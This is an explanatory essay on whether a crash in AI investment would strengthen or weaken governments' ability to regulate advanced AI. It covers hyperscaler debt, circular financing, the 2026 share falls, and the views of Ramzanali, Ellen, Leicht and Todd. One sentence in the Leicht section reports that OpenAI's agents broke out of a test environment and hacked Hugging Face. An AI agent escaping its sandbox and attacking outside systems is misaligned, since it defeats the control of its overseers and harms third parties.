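# Would an AI investment crash weaken society's ability to govern advanced AI?

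## The AI investment boom, the 2026 share falls and what governing AI requires

An AI investment crash is a large, lasting fall in the value of artificial intelligence companies and in investment in them, whether or not the technology stops improving. By the autumn of 2026, many economists and officials thought a crash was possible. AI companies and their suppliers were spending on a scale with few precedents, revenue lagged far behind, and AI shares had begun to fall hard. Governments had started to write rules for advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems and their successors) and to hire people who can test it. Some people expect a crash to make stronger rules easier to adopt, others expect it to discredit the case for having any rules, and others doubt that it would change much.

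### Who pays for the boom

Most of the money goes into compute, meaning the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta do most of the spending. They put more than $210 billion into capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their forecasts for the whole year total $720 billion to $740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

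Estimates of the revenue needed to justify this investment differ widely. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, March 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, cites two. J.P. Morgan analysts expected $5 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years and thought the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it. Bain & Company put the necessary revenue at $2 trillion a year. The report gives 2025 revenue as $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models). Revenue has grown quickly since. OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion of annualised revenue (a recent month's sales scaled up to a year), according to media reports relayed in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But that figure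 had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter.

The biggest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, can't cover trillions of dollars of investment from savings, so they borrow. Ramzanali put their combined cash and liquid assets at a little over $350 billion, about half of what four of them now plan to spend in 2026 alone. On his figures, Google's parent Alphabet carried $14 billion to $15 billion of long-term debt for years and then $49 billion in 2025, while Meta went from none in 2021 to $59 billion. Borrowing has accelerated since his report. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or around 8% of all bonds from companies with solid credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

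Bonds appear on a company's books, but much of the other borrowing doesn't. A good deal of that other borrowing is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the public bond market. Ramzanali explains how Meta used private credit for a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Meta and the fund manager Blue Owl Capital set up a separate legal entity, which borrowed the money on the strength of a purchase commitment from Meta. The entity holds the debt, so Meta's balance sheet shows neither the debt nor the building. According to a December 2025 count that Ramzanali cites, entities like this held at least $120 billion of tech companies' data-centre debt. Pension funds and insurers supply part of the money that private credit funds lend, so people who never bought an AI share could lose money if a data centre failed.

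Smaller cloud firms, or neoclouds, take bigger risks. CoreWeave, the best known, buys AI chips and rents out access to them. Ramzanali gives its debt as $14 billion, nearly a third of it due in 2026, against 2025 revenue of $5 billion. Neoclouds also borrow against their chips, and such loans came to more than $20 billion across the industry. If demand for AI computing dropped, the chips would lose value just when the borrowers could no longer pay.

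Some suppliers also invest in their own customers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the neoclouds, and those companies spend heavily on Nvidia's chips, directly or through cloud providers. Microsoft and Amazon both invest in OpenAI and sell it computing. Ramzanali calls this circular equity financing and objects to it for two reasons. First, some of the supplier's sales are paid for with its own money, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Second, financial trouble at either the supplier or the customer can hurt the other. If OpenAI had to cut its spending, for example, its suppliers would lose orders and their stakes in OpenAI would lose value.

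In the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, the telecoms equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco financed more than $10 billion of their customers' purchases. Ramzanali regards most of this financing as more ordinary than today's, since vendors have long lent to buyers. He thinks equity stakes on today's scale are new and more worrying, and he wants Congress to ban them if they help to cause a crash. However, loans may be riskier than equity, because a customer's default can cause the lender to fail too, whereas a shareholder is owed no repayment and simply takes the loss. By that reasoning, the supplier guarantees are more dangerous than the stakes. Duprey (2026), in *"Bank of Nvidia" Has $164.5 Billion Riding on the AI Boom*, describes Nvidia guarantees lasting up to 20 years.

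In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to another. The Bank also put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The figure combines existing debt with leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. It is not an estimate of losses, because most of these obligations would cost nothing extra if the boom continued and the companies used what they had ordered.

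### The share falls of autumn 2026

AI shares fell in a series of sharp drops. The broad market's worst day was Thursday 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, as investors worried about returns on AI spending and new limits on data centres. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, and the broader S&P 500 lost 4.4%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025 (Stanciuc 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, did much worse, falling more than 10% for two months in a row for the first time since autumn 2008 (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). It then fell another 6.4% on 4 December, one day after closing above 10,000 (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

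| Date (2026) | Index | Fall | Closing level | Distance below record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Nasdaq Composite | 5.5% in a day | 24,315 | 11.9% (October record) |
| October and November | PHLX Semiconductor | 25.3% in two months | 9,439 | 35.5% (June record) |
| 4 December | Nasdaq Composite | 2.4% in a day | 24,187 | about 12% |
| 4 December | PHLX Semiconductor | 6.4% in a day | 9,362 | about 36% |

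After a month of violent swings, the Nasdaq stood about half a percent below its close on 5 November. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported on 27 November that the month was likely to be the worst November since 2008. In December the chip index was more than a third below its June level but still some 32% above its level at the start of the year.

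The fall in chip shares is large, but it is unclear whether it will last, since the same index fell 20.6% in July and then recovered much of that loss. For comparison, the Nasdaq lost about 80% between March 2000 and October 2002. The definition of an AI investment crash also covers spending, and the evidence on spending up to October points away from a crash. Third-quarter spending set a record. Between July and October, the upper end of the four biggest spenders' combined forecast for the year fell by only $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity to Microsoft. These forecasts predate the November share falls, so little can be concluded from them about 2027.

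AI models have kept improving. In the same summary that warned about AI financing, the Bank of England observed that frontier capabilities had continued to grow since July, notably in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control such agents. Share prices can fall while models improve, because they reflect the profits that investors expect, and a company can build a better model without finding anyone to pay more for it. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the same months that it released its latest model, GPT-6.2. A crash would not take away what companies have already built, either. A bankrupt cloud firm's data centre still works, and a creditor or a rival can buy it cheaply.

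### Sector crash and economy-wide crash

The consequences for governments depend heavily on how far the losses spread. A sector crash would mostly hurt the technology industry, while an economy-wide crash would also hurt banks, jobs and public finances. Ramzanali makes the same distinction and uses the dot-com bust as his model of a sector crash. In his account, hyperscalers would find borrowing harder and more expensive, halt data-centre projects, lay off staff and cut research, while neoclouds and builders that depend on their orders would go out of business.

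The word "mostly" matters in that definition, as the dot-com bust shows. In Silicon Valley, 200,000 people lost their jobs, and 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies had disappeared by mid-2003. The United States also went into recession in March 2001, though the attacks of 11 September that year make some of the damage hard to attribute to the bust.

The 2008 financial crisis is the standard example of a crash that spreads through the wider economy. Nearly nine million Americans lost jobs, ten million lost homes, and household wealth fell by $17 trillion. Ramzanali argues that an AI crash could spread in a similar way. Lenders with heavy losses on data centres would lend less to everyone else, firms in unrelated industries would cut back, and their workers would spend less. He points to the web of debt and cross-holdings and to the size of AI-related investment, which accounted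 for over 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That percentage probably overstates the economy's dependence on AI investment, because much of the spending went on imported chips, and economists subtract imports when they calculate growth.

So far the losses look confined to one sector. On 4 December more S&P 500 shares rose than fell even as the index dropped 1.5%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), published shortly before the market closed. The Bank of England found that spillovers between markets had been limited. The jobs data are less clear. US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November after adding 144,000 in October, yet unemployment fell to 4%, partly because people stopped looking for work. One month of data can't show whether AI played a part.

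Officials and former officials are still watching for an economy-wide crash. Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025, said in November that AI was already in a bubble whose collapse could bring a recession before the 2028 presidential election. He was unsure whether that recession would be mild or severe, according to Anadolu Agency's *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (2026). The Bank of England pointed out that government debt is rising across the world, which leaves governments with less room to respond to a shock. A crash confined to the AI sector would somewhat reduce tax receipts, but after an economy-wide crash a finance ministry would have to pay for unemployment and perhaps bank rescues, and an AI regulator would have to compete with both for funding.

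### What a society needs to govern AI

A society's capacity to govern AI depends on legal powers, money and staff, technical knowledge, public support, and companies that officials can hold to account. A crash could strengthen some of these and weaken others, so it helps to know the current state of each.

Legal powers have grown quickly, mostly in American states and in Europe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. It also requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according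 to a November 2026 summary in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as a first for any state.

New York's AI law covers developers with revenue above a threshold, so a fall in share price alone does not change a company's duties. OpenAI's current sales are about a hundred times the threshold, but a smaller developer whose sales collapsed could fall below it and no longer be covered while still running a capable model.

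The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Separate duties cover high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but at the height of the boom EU lawmakers postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

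The US federal government has shown that it can act fast with older powers. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from other users in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone (Constantin, 2026, *The AI bubble, the bills, and the bans*). The order was powerful but very imprecise. It restricted access by nationality, and those it shut out included the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had joined a programme for testing software defences only days before.

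Officials' funding and staffing limit how much of this law they can enforce, because they have to read the frameworks, investigate the incidents and check the audits. The European Commission's AI Office does that work in Europe, and attorneys general and other agencies with many other duties do it in the US states.

AI companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and governments have tried to build up some of their own mainly through AI institutes. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both have relied on public budgets to test advanced models, sometimes before release, and advise on the risks. Both started without legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so they have also relied on agreements with developers.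 An institute without such powers needs companies that are willing to cooperate and can spare the engineers to do it.

Public support for governing AI is harder to judge. Gioino (2026) reported in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that American voters passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data-centre construction in the November 2026 midterms. The results show that voters are politically engaged, but a vote against a data centre may reflect concern about electricity bills or land rather than any view on how governments should test AI models.

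Finally, governing AI requires companies that officials can hold to account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and a company that writes its own framework can also rewrite it. The new state laws let officials check a company against its published framework. Stock-market rules also help, because listed companies must publish regular accounts by a deadline. Nvidia missed one on 4 December, when its quarterly report was due, and its shares fell nearly 8% that day. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, would come under the same rules if it went ahead. If a crash led it to call off the sale, investors and regulators would not get those regular accounts from one of the few companies that build advanced AI.

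## The view that a crash would open the way to stronger rules

A company whose shares are rising can promise politicians jobs and growth, warn that regulation would send both abroad, and pay for campaigns against legislators who disagree. People who think a crash would help governance expect it to shrink all these advantages together. Asad Ramzanali, who wrote the report *After the AI Crash*, drafted many technology bills for members of Congress and says they failed to advance. He told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that he wrote the report because "politics change drastically during a crisis".

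### Policy windows and the aftermath of bubbles

Political scientists call such a moment a policy window. The term comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed American officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in the late 1970s to find out why some issues reach the top of the government's agenda and others don't. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three processes that run more or less independently. Officials learn of problems through disasters, statistics or complaints. Specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. Politics shifts with elections, the public mood and the strength of interest groups. When the three line up, a law that had no chance the year before can pass. The window is usually short, because attention moves on, sympathetic officials leave, or Congress passes something and considers the matter closed.

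In this account, a crash creates a problem and may change the politics, but it doesn't produce a proposal or determine which one people will attach to the problem. Banking reformers, trade unions, antitrust lawyers and AI safety campaigners would each propose the solution they already supported.

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argued that five technological revolutions since the 1770s, from mechanised cotton mills to computers, each followed a similar course over roughly half a century. For the first few decades, investors pour money into the new industry and build more than anyone can yet use. Laws and public institutions still suit the previous technology, and governments rarely want to restrain finance while it is making people rich. Then a crash discredits the financiers, leaves cheap infrastructure behind and gives governments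 the support they need to regulate. If they use it, the technology spreads through the whole economy and more people share the gains. The clearest case is mass production, where the boom of the 1920s ended in the crash of 1929, and the New Deal and the post-war welfare state followed.

If AI followed the same course, the rules would catch up after a crash. But Perez had only five cases and dated their phases with hindsight, and the adjustment after 1929 took more than a decade and a world war. In 2002 she placed the turning point for computing at the dot-com crash. After the 2008 crash, she treated both crashes as parts of one long turning point. A theory with such loose timing is little help in predicting what legislators would do in the two years after AI shares collapsed. Perez has also described AI as a late part of the computing revolution rather than a new revolution. On that view,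 an AI crash would be a third chance to complete an adjustment that the two earlier crashes left unfinished.

It is also doubtful that a crash would leave behind cheap infrastructure that lasts. Railway track and fibre-optic cable last for decades. AI chips last less than ten years, and much less at full use, according to Scherer (2026), in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute. They also lose value every year as newer chips come out. The buildings and power lines would last long after a crash, but most of the money goes on equipment that wouldn't.

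### Ramzanali's case for preparing early

Ramzanali's argument is close to Kingdon's. He thinks Congress rushes after a crisis, passing what it can draft quickly and shelving reforms that need more time. He cites as a warning the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law to follow the 2008 crash. Congress could have separated ordinary banking from investment banking again, as the Glass-Steagall provisions of 1933 had done. Instead it created a council of regulators to identify the firms whose failure would endanger the financial system, and Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list when it failed in 2023. Ramzanali told Hendrix that many of the bolder ideas, such as banking services at post offices, were not properly discussed until about five years after the crisis.

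His example of successful preparation is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, had proposed a similar agency in the summer of 2007, so the idea was already available when Congress looked for reforms. In her article, *Unsafe at Any Rate*, she pointed out that a federal agency kept dangerous toasters off the market but no agency did the same for dangerous mortgages.

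Warren's proposal is a good example, but being ready was only part of the reason it worked. It also fitted the problem, since bad mortgages had helped cause the crisis and the new agency would police mortgages. Warren had been in Washington since late 2008, chairing the panel that oversaw the bank rescue, and her party held the White House and large majorities in both houses of Congress. A law on testing AI models for dangerous abilities would fit a wave of data-centre defaults much less well. Its supporters would have to convince Congress that reckless borrowing by AI companies was a reason to regulate how they build their models.

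Haste is also a questionable explanation for Dodd-Frank's flaws. President Obama signed it 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, which is not a rush by the standards of Congress. Scherer blames industry influence, which weakened the bill before it passed and its enforcement afterwards. A proposal drafted in advance would fix much of the trouble if haste caused it, but if Scherer is right, the bank lobby would have worked to weaken a well-drafted bill too.

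### What Ramzanali proposes, and what it would do about advanced AI

Ramzanali sets out eight groups of measures, most of which concern finance, competition or work. He describes terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons as a separate crisis that needs its own planning.

| Proposal | Main purpose | Bearing on the dangers of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban circular stakes and hidden debt, end state subsidies for data centres | Finance | Indirect: officials would see who funds developers |
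| Prosecute fraud | Finance | Slight |
| Build a public cloud from failed data centres | Competition, research | Some: outsiders could afford to test models |
| Pay for AI research with public purposes | Science | Slight, unless it included safety |
| Extend unemployment insurance, create public jobs for digital workers, curb workplace surveillance | Labour | Indirect: governments could hire technical staff |
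| Separate AI models from data centres | Competition, finance | Some, but uncertain in direction |
| Regulate models, cloud computing and chips like utilities, under a new digital regulator | Competition, privacy | The most, if Congress widened the regulator's remit |
| Ban advertising, prices and wages based on surveillance | Privacy, labour | Slight |

Ramzanali would require cloud providers to know their customers, as banks must. Of his proposals, this is the closest to the dangers of advanced AI, though it takes up only three words in a list of rules for those providers. Training an advanced model takes an enormous amount of computing, and many developers rent it, so a provider that checked identities could tell officials who was training at that scale. He also wants cloud providers to serve customers without discrimination. Congress would have to write that duty carefully, or a provider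 might have to serve a customer it had good reason to fear.

The new regulator would administer rules on privacy, competition and transparency. The United States has no federal regulator of this kind. Ramzanali gives the regulator no part in testing models for severe risks, but it would have legal powers and a staff that knew the industry, and Congress would find it easier to add safety to its duties than to start another agency.

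Ramzanali expects bankruptcy courts to auction data centres cheaply, and he wants the national laboratories and state computing centres to bid on them for the public cloud. The computers could join the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that already gives scientists computing time. Academic researchers and government testers could then run experiments they can't afford now. Chips lose value quickly, though, so if Congress took three years to approve the money, the buildings would still be useful but the equipment would be old. Cheap computing also wouldn't give researchers access to models that developers keep private.

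Ramzanali's most radical idea is to separate AI models from data centres. He calls it a Glass-Steagall for AI, after the law that forced J.P. Morgan to split into a commercial bank and an investment bank. A company that develops models could not own data centres, chip businesses or power plants, though it could still rent computing. Alphabet would sell Google Cloud and its chip division, Microsoft would spin off Azure, and Nvidia would sell its stakes in AI developers. Ramzanali wants this because speculation about models now drives overbuilding of data centres, and suppliers with no stake in a developer would be warier of financing it.

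The effects on advanced AI could go either way. Developers would have to persuade outside investors to fund each larger model, which might slow them down. Independent data-centre owners would have no stake in the models and less reason to hide what a customer was doing. But a developer that lost its parent's money might cut safety work before training, and none of these changes would require anyone to test a model.

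His plan for public jobs might also help AI regulators, although that is not its purpose. It copies the Works Progress Administration, which employed about eight million people during and after the Depression, and would match laid-off programmers with federal, state and local governments that need them. AI regulators need programmers too, and they rarely get the chance to hire while the industry is laying people off.

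### Ellen's case for an organised movement

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the research programme AI Safety Camp, wants to use a crash to restrict AI development itself. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Ellen, 2025), he argued that "a crash will weaken the labs". He expected executives short of money to struggle to resist a coordinated campaign, journalists to turn on companies they had praised, and the public to be angry about the waste and harm.

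Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a "warning shot", rather than a crash, to change politics. A warning shot is an accident or near-catastrophe serious enough to frighten governments. Ellen would rather not wait for one, because nobody knows when it would come and a convincing one implies that models are already dangerous. Even then, he thinks, the industry could find backers for supposedly safer versions. A near-catastrophe also might not lead to sensible action. He cites research that makes viruses more dangerous, which continued after people traced a possible catastrophe back to it.

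He thinks the AI safety community is in a poor position to use a crash. Its leading figures have worked inside companies and governments on the assumption that AI will soon be very powerful, and he concedes that people would ridicule that message in a slump. The community also lacks experience of building coalitions and of civil disobedience. So he wants to fund a separate movement that would bring together artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists, religious groups and families harmed by deepfakes. His post is part of a series, *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, and one of the series' stated aims is to explain "how to fund a resistance movement".

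The post has no plan, as the first commenter complained, and Ellen promised one later. Its list of allies is also a problem for anyone concerned mainly with advanced AI. Those groups could probably agree on copyright, deepfakes and data centres, but few of them would be interested in tests for dangerous capabilities, and Ellen expects the public to be sceptical of talk about such dangers after a crash. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), an earlier online discussion, contains more specific ideas. One participant suggested using the lull in lobbying to secure controls on large models, enforcement before harm occurs and international treaties. Ellen was considering premarket approval, under which a developer would need a regulator's permission before releasing a product. These are the camp's proposals aimed most directly at advanced AI, and they are also its least developed.

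Vladimir Nesov gave the strongest reply to Ellen's post. He pointed out that AI developers can cut training and research at short notice, while the companies that built the data centres are stuck with them. In his view, a slowdown would therefore hurt cloud providers most and make computing cheap, which might leave developers about as well off as before. Ellen accepted much of this, and also worried that researchers with cheap chips and no pressure to ship products might invent more efficient kinds of AI. He concluded that a crash alone would not stop AI companies.

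### MacCarthy and the Open Markets Institute

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, also wants governments to prepare, but much of what he suggests doesn't need a policy window. In *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (MacCarthy, 2025), he warns that utilities are building power stations and grid connections for data centres, and that households could end up paying for this infrastructure if the data centres close. He wants regulators to put data centres in a separate price class, charge them a non-refundable connection fee, and make them guarantee minimum payments regardless of how much power they use. He also wants governments to plan to buy distressed energy assets, and to subsidise the use of AI in fields such as health care and education rather than the building of larger models.

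The electricity rules are practical because regulators can adopt them during the boom. They would also keep one predictable source of anger from weakening public support for governing AI. But MacCarthy's advice on models depends on his view in November 2025 that they were "probably about as good as they are going to get", and they have improved a great deal since. A government that followed that advice would have paid little attention to the systems that now need the most oversight.

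Scherer would let failing AI companies fail, help workers and pensioners instead, and then reform finance. He would stop the largest technology companies from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the neoclouds cheaply in a slump. He would also ban circular financing, close the loopholes that let firms hide debt in shell companies, and treat cloud computing as a utility. One of his reforms would directly help officials hold developers to account by making large private companies follow the same disclosure laws as listed ones. According to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*, that would cover OpenAI and Anthropic even if a crash stopped the share sales for which they filed in June 2026.

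Scherer's reforms leave out catastrophic risk because he doesn't believe in it. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for taking warnings about superintelligence seriously, and argues that policymakers who accept the industry's claims about AI's power end up debating on the industry's terms. He and Ellen would both like to see the companies weakened, but they make awkward allies. Campaigners using Scherer's message would tell legislators that the technology is overrated, and legislators who believed them would have little reason to fund testing.

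### Do companies lose influence when they lose money?

All these plans assume that the industry would be easier to defeat after a crash. Some of the history supports this. After the savings and loan collapse of the 1980s, when many small mortgage lenders failed, prosecutors charged about 1,000 people and won more than 800 convictions. Courts convicted thirty Enron executives, and the chief executive of WorldCom went to prison. After 2008, as Ramzanali recounts, only one American banker went to prison, and he was mid-level. Ramzanali draws a lesson about prosecutors' resolve. But Enron and WorldCom went bankrupt, whereas the government kept most of the big banks from failing, and a bankrupt company has no lobbyists. The comparison is rough, because the evidence of crime differed from case to case, but it suggests that a company's influence depends more on whether it survives than on how much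 it loses.

Companies in trouble can also be persuasive. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, investors and founders warned that American innovation was at stake, and within a weekend the government had guaranteed all its deposits. Scherer describes a pressure campaign by technology insiders and expects AI companies to make similar arguments. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he gives private credit funds as another example. The Trump administration moved in 2025 to open workers' retirement accounts to private funds, and within months many of the funds were struggling to repay investors who wanted to leave. Scherer regards the change as a hidden bailout. The timing is consistent with that view, but the funds had obvious reasons to want the money in good years too. Crypto companies were spending heavily on elections two years after their industry crashed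 in 2022.

Public hostility does constrain companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal guarantee for AI infrastructure, and the backlash led the company to retreat and the White House to disown the idea. But that happened at the height of the boom, so it isn't evidence that companies lose influence when they lose money. Scherer thinks the industry has since turned to less visible help, such as defence contracts. Campaigners at the Revolving Door Project warn that rescued companies stay grateful only until "a better offer comes along", and then back politicians who favour less regulation.

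The effect would also depend on how far the losses spread. A crash confined to the AI sector might leave AI companies without political allies, but it would also give Congress little reason to hurry. An economy-wide crash would force Congress to act, but members would be looking for ways to save jobs and could be very receptive to an industry that offered to resume building. During the 2008 financial crisis, the House of Representatives voted down the bank rescue on 29 September and passed an amended version four days later.

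Lobbying also costs little compared with data centres, so a company can cancel a $10 billion building and keep all its lobbyists. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could lose a great deal on AI and still fund lobbying from their older businesses. The firms Ramzanali expects to fail are mostly neoclouds and the separate entities that own data centres, and they include none of the leading frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed than the four giants because they have no older business to fall back on. If one of the giants bought either company, though, the buyer's lobbyists would defend it.

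## The view that a crash would discredit the case for governing advanced AI

Ramzanali and Ellen expect a crash to weaken the AI companies but not the standing of the people calling for rules. In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht argued that those people could lose standing too. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, published the essay in August 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. Many people had expected GPT-5 to be a much bigger advance.

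Leicht argues that most experts on advanced AI gained their influence by correctly telling officials that AI would improve faster than the mainstream expected. Their proposals depend on officials continuing to believe them, because a government that expects modest improvements has little reason to prepare for much more capable models. If AI shares collapsed, many officials would conclude that the experts had exaggerated, even if the models were still improving. Leicht calls the policy debate "overexposed", like an investor with too much money in one company.

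### A crash without a technical failure

Leicht thinks AI is a real technology but that there is a bubble in AI investment. Nobody can invest directly in AI progress, only in chips, data centres and companies whose fortunes depend loosely on it, and some of these investments can pay off only if others fail. For example, the United Arab Emirates wants to host computing for the whole world, while other governments are paying for their own data centres so that they don't need anyone else's. Model developers are also competing for profits with the start-ups that build products on their models. As it becomes clearer which investments will succeed, investors will sell the others.

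Politics could then make the fall worse. AI companies need permits, electricity, favourable copyright decisions and government contracts, so investors care whether officials are enthusiastic about AI. If officials become less enthusiastic, investors sell, and the falling prices make officials less enthusiastic still. Leicht expects the big developers to survive this with somewhat less computing power and staff, since investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years' computing. Governments would still need good rules but would be less inclined to pass them.

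### What Leicht thinks a crash would damage

Leicht expects four political consequences, beginning with damage to the experts' credibility. Officials keep meeting notes and memos, and after a crash they would compare these records with what the experts were then saying. Developers are the most exposed, because they made the boldest predictions in the most public places. But independent experts have also tended to present the most dramatic test results and investment figures and to leave out their doubts.

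Policies that favour the industry would lose credibility too. Governments justified faster permits and subsidies for AI as a way to secure economic and military leadership. After a crash, environmentalists, copyright holders, trade unions and critics of big technology companies could say that officials had been chasing a fantasy. Leicht counts this as damage, but Ellen wants several of these groups in his coalition, and Ramzanali would welcome an end to the subsidies. Supporters of stronger rules would lose mainly if the backlash also reached the AI institutes. That could happen in the United States, where the AI Action Plan promised the industry faster permits and also gave the American institute much of its work.

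Leicht is most convincing about policy on catastrophic risks, which he thought was already in trouble. In his account, people on the American right reject the regulation, while people on the left distrust forecasts of rapid progress because they associate them with Silicon Valley. A crash would give both sides an excuse to drop the subject. Since he wrote, though, some of the danger has become real, so officials can worry about it without believing any forecast. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

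Finally, Leicht expects a crash to strengthen anti-AI populism. He fears that politicians hostile to technology would use it to dismiss everything experts say about AI and pass whatever crackdown was popular. He cites as an early sign of this populism the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws from a bill. The example fits his argument poorly, because the ban might have prevented California and New York from enforcing the rules they have since made for frontier developers, and populism helped to defeat it.

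### Todd's earlier warning

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a similar argument in May 2024. He noted that share options then implied about a 15% chance of Nvidia's price falling by more than half within a year. He thought a crash in AI shares could make people who had warned loudly about AI look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble. New policy would be harder to pass for some years because the issue would seem less urgent. Many donors to AI safety work hold AI shares or other assets that would fall too, so advocates could have less money when they needed to answer their critics.

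Todd did not think this reaction would be rational. A 50% fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of when AI would transform the economy, but it would barely change his view of how much effort safety deserves. He took some consolation from the fact that if a crash slowed AI down, the danger would recede while the advocates were weak. But he accepted that the advocates could lose money and influence without AI slowing much, which Leicht also worries about.

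Some critics already make the charge that Todd predicted. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that predictions of imminent human-level AI were very wrong and sped up the development that the forecasters wanted to slow. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls those predictions "nearly without exception, wrong". Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to human-level AI, has called for strong regulation. So an official could stop believing in imminent human-level AI and still support rules, if those rules also addressed harms that today's models can cause.

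Mock's verdict is too sweeping, at least for short-term forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group, compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 with the results. The forecasters were about right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. They were too cautious on a test of simple computer tasks, where the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%, and on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The forecasters' record is weak evidence about predictions of human-level AI by a particular year, which are the ones critics would quote after a crash.

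### Whether advocates should keep quiet

In 2024 Todd advised going on record that a crash was possible and not overselling what AI would do in the short term. Fifteen months later Leicht thought it was too late for this, because sceptics would quote any new caution as a sign that the collapse had begun. He thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was trying to put such a warning on record when he said there was a bubble, and that policymakers could see what Altman was doing.

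Leicht therefore advises people whose reputations rest on bold forecasts to "do nothing" if a crash comes and to stay out of sight until interest in AI recovers, because every appearance would remind officials of what they used to say. Leicht thinks it would be a mistake for them to keep explaining in public that they had only predicted some narrower technical trend, even if that is true.

Advocates of AI governance would also take a risk by staying silent after a crash. If Kingdon is right that policy windows close quickly, advocates who wait for the mood to improve may miss the months in which Congress writes new laws. Missing them would matter little if Congress were dealing with hidden debt and bankrupt data centres, on which AI safety experts have no special knowledge. But it would matter a lot if Congress were creating the digital regulator that Ramzanali wants, because somebody has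 to propose that the regulator test models for severe risks. Advocates could send people whose reputations never depended on fast progress, such as security specialists who can describe what today's models do.

Leicht concedes that a small crash might help, as long as serious people kept their credibility. Policymakers tend to judge AI by the products companies release, and he thinks this hides some of the largest risks, including those from models that developers use only internally. If a crash made products a less reliable guide to progress, policymakers might pay more attention to what happens before a release.

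### The reaction to GPT-5

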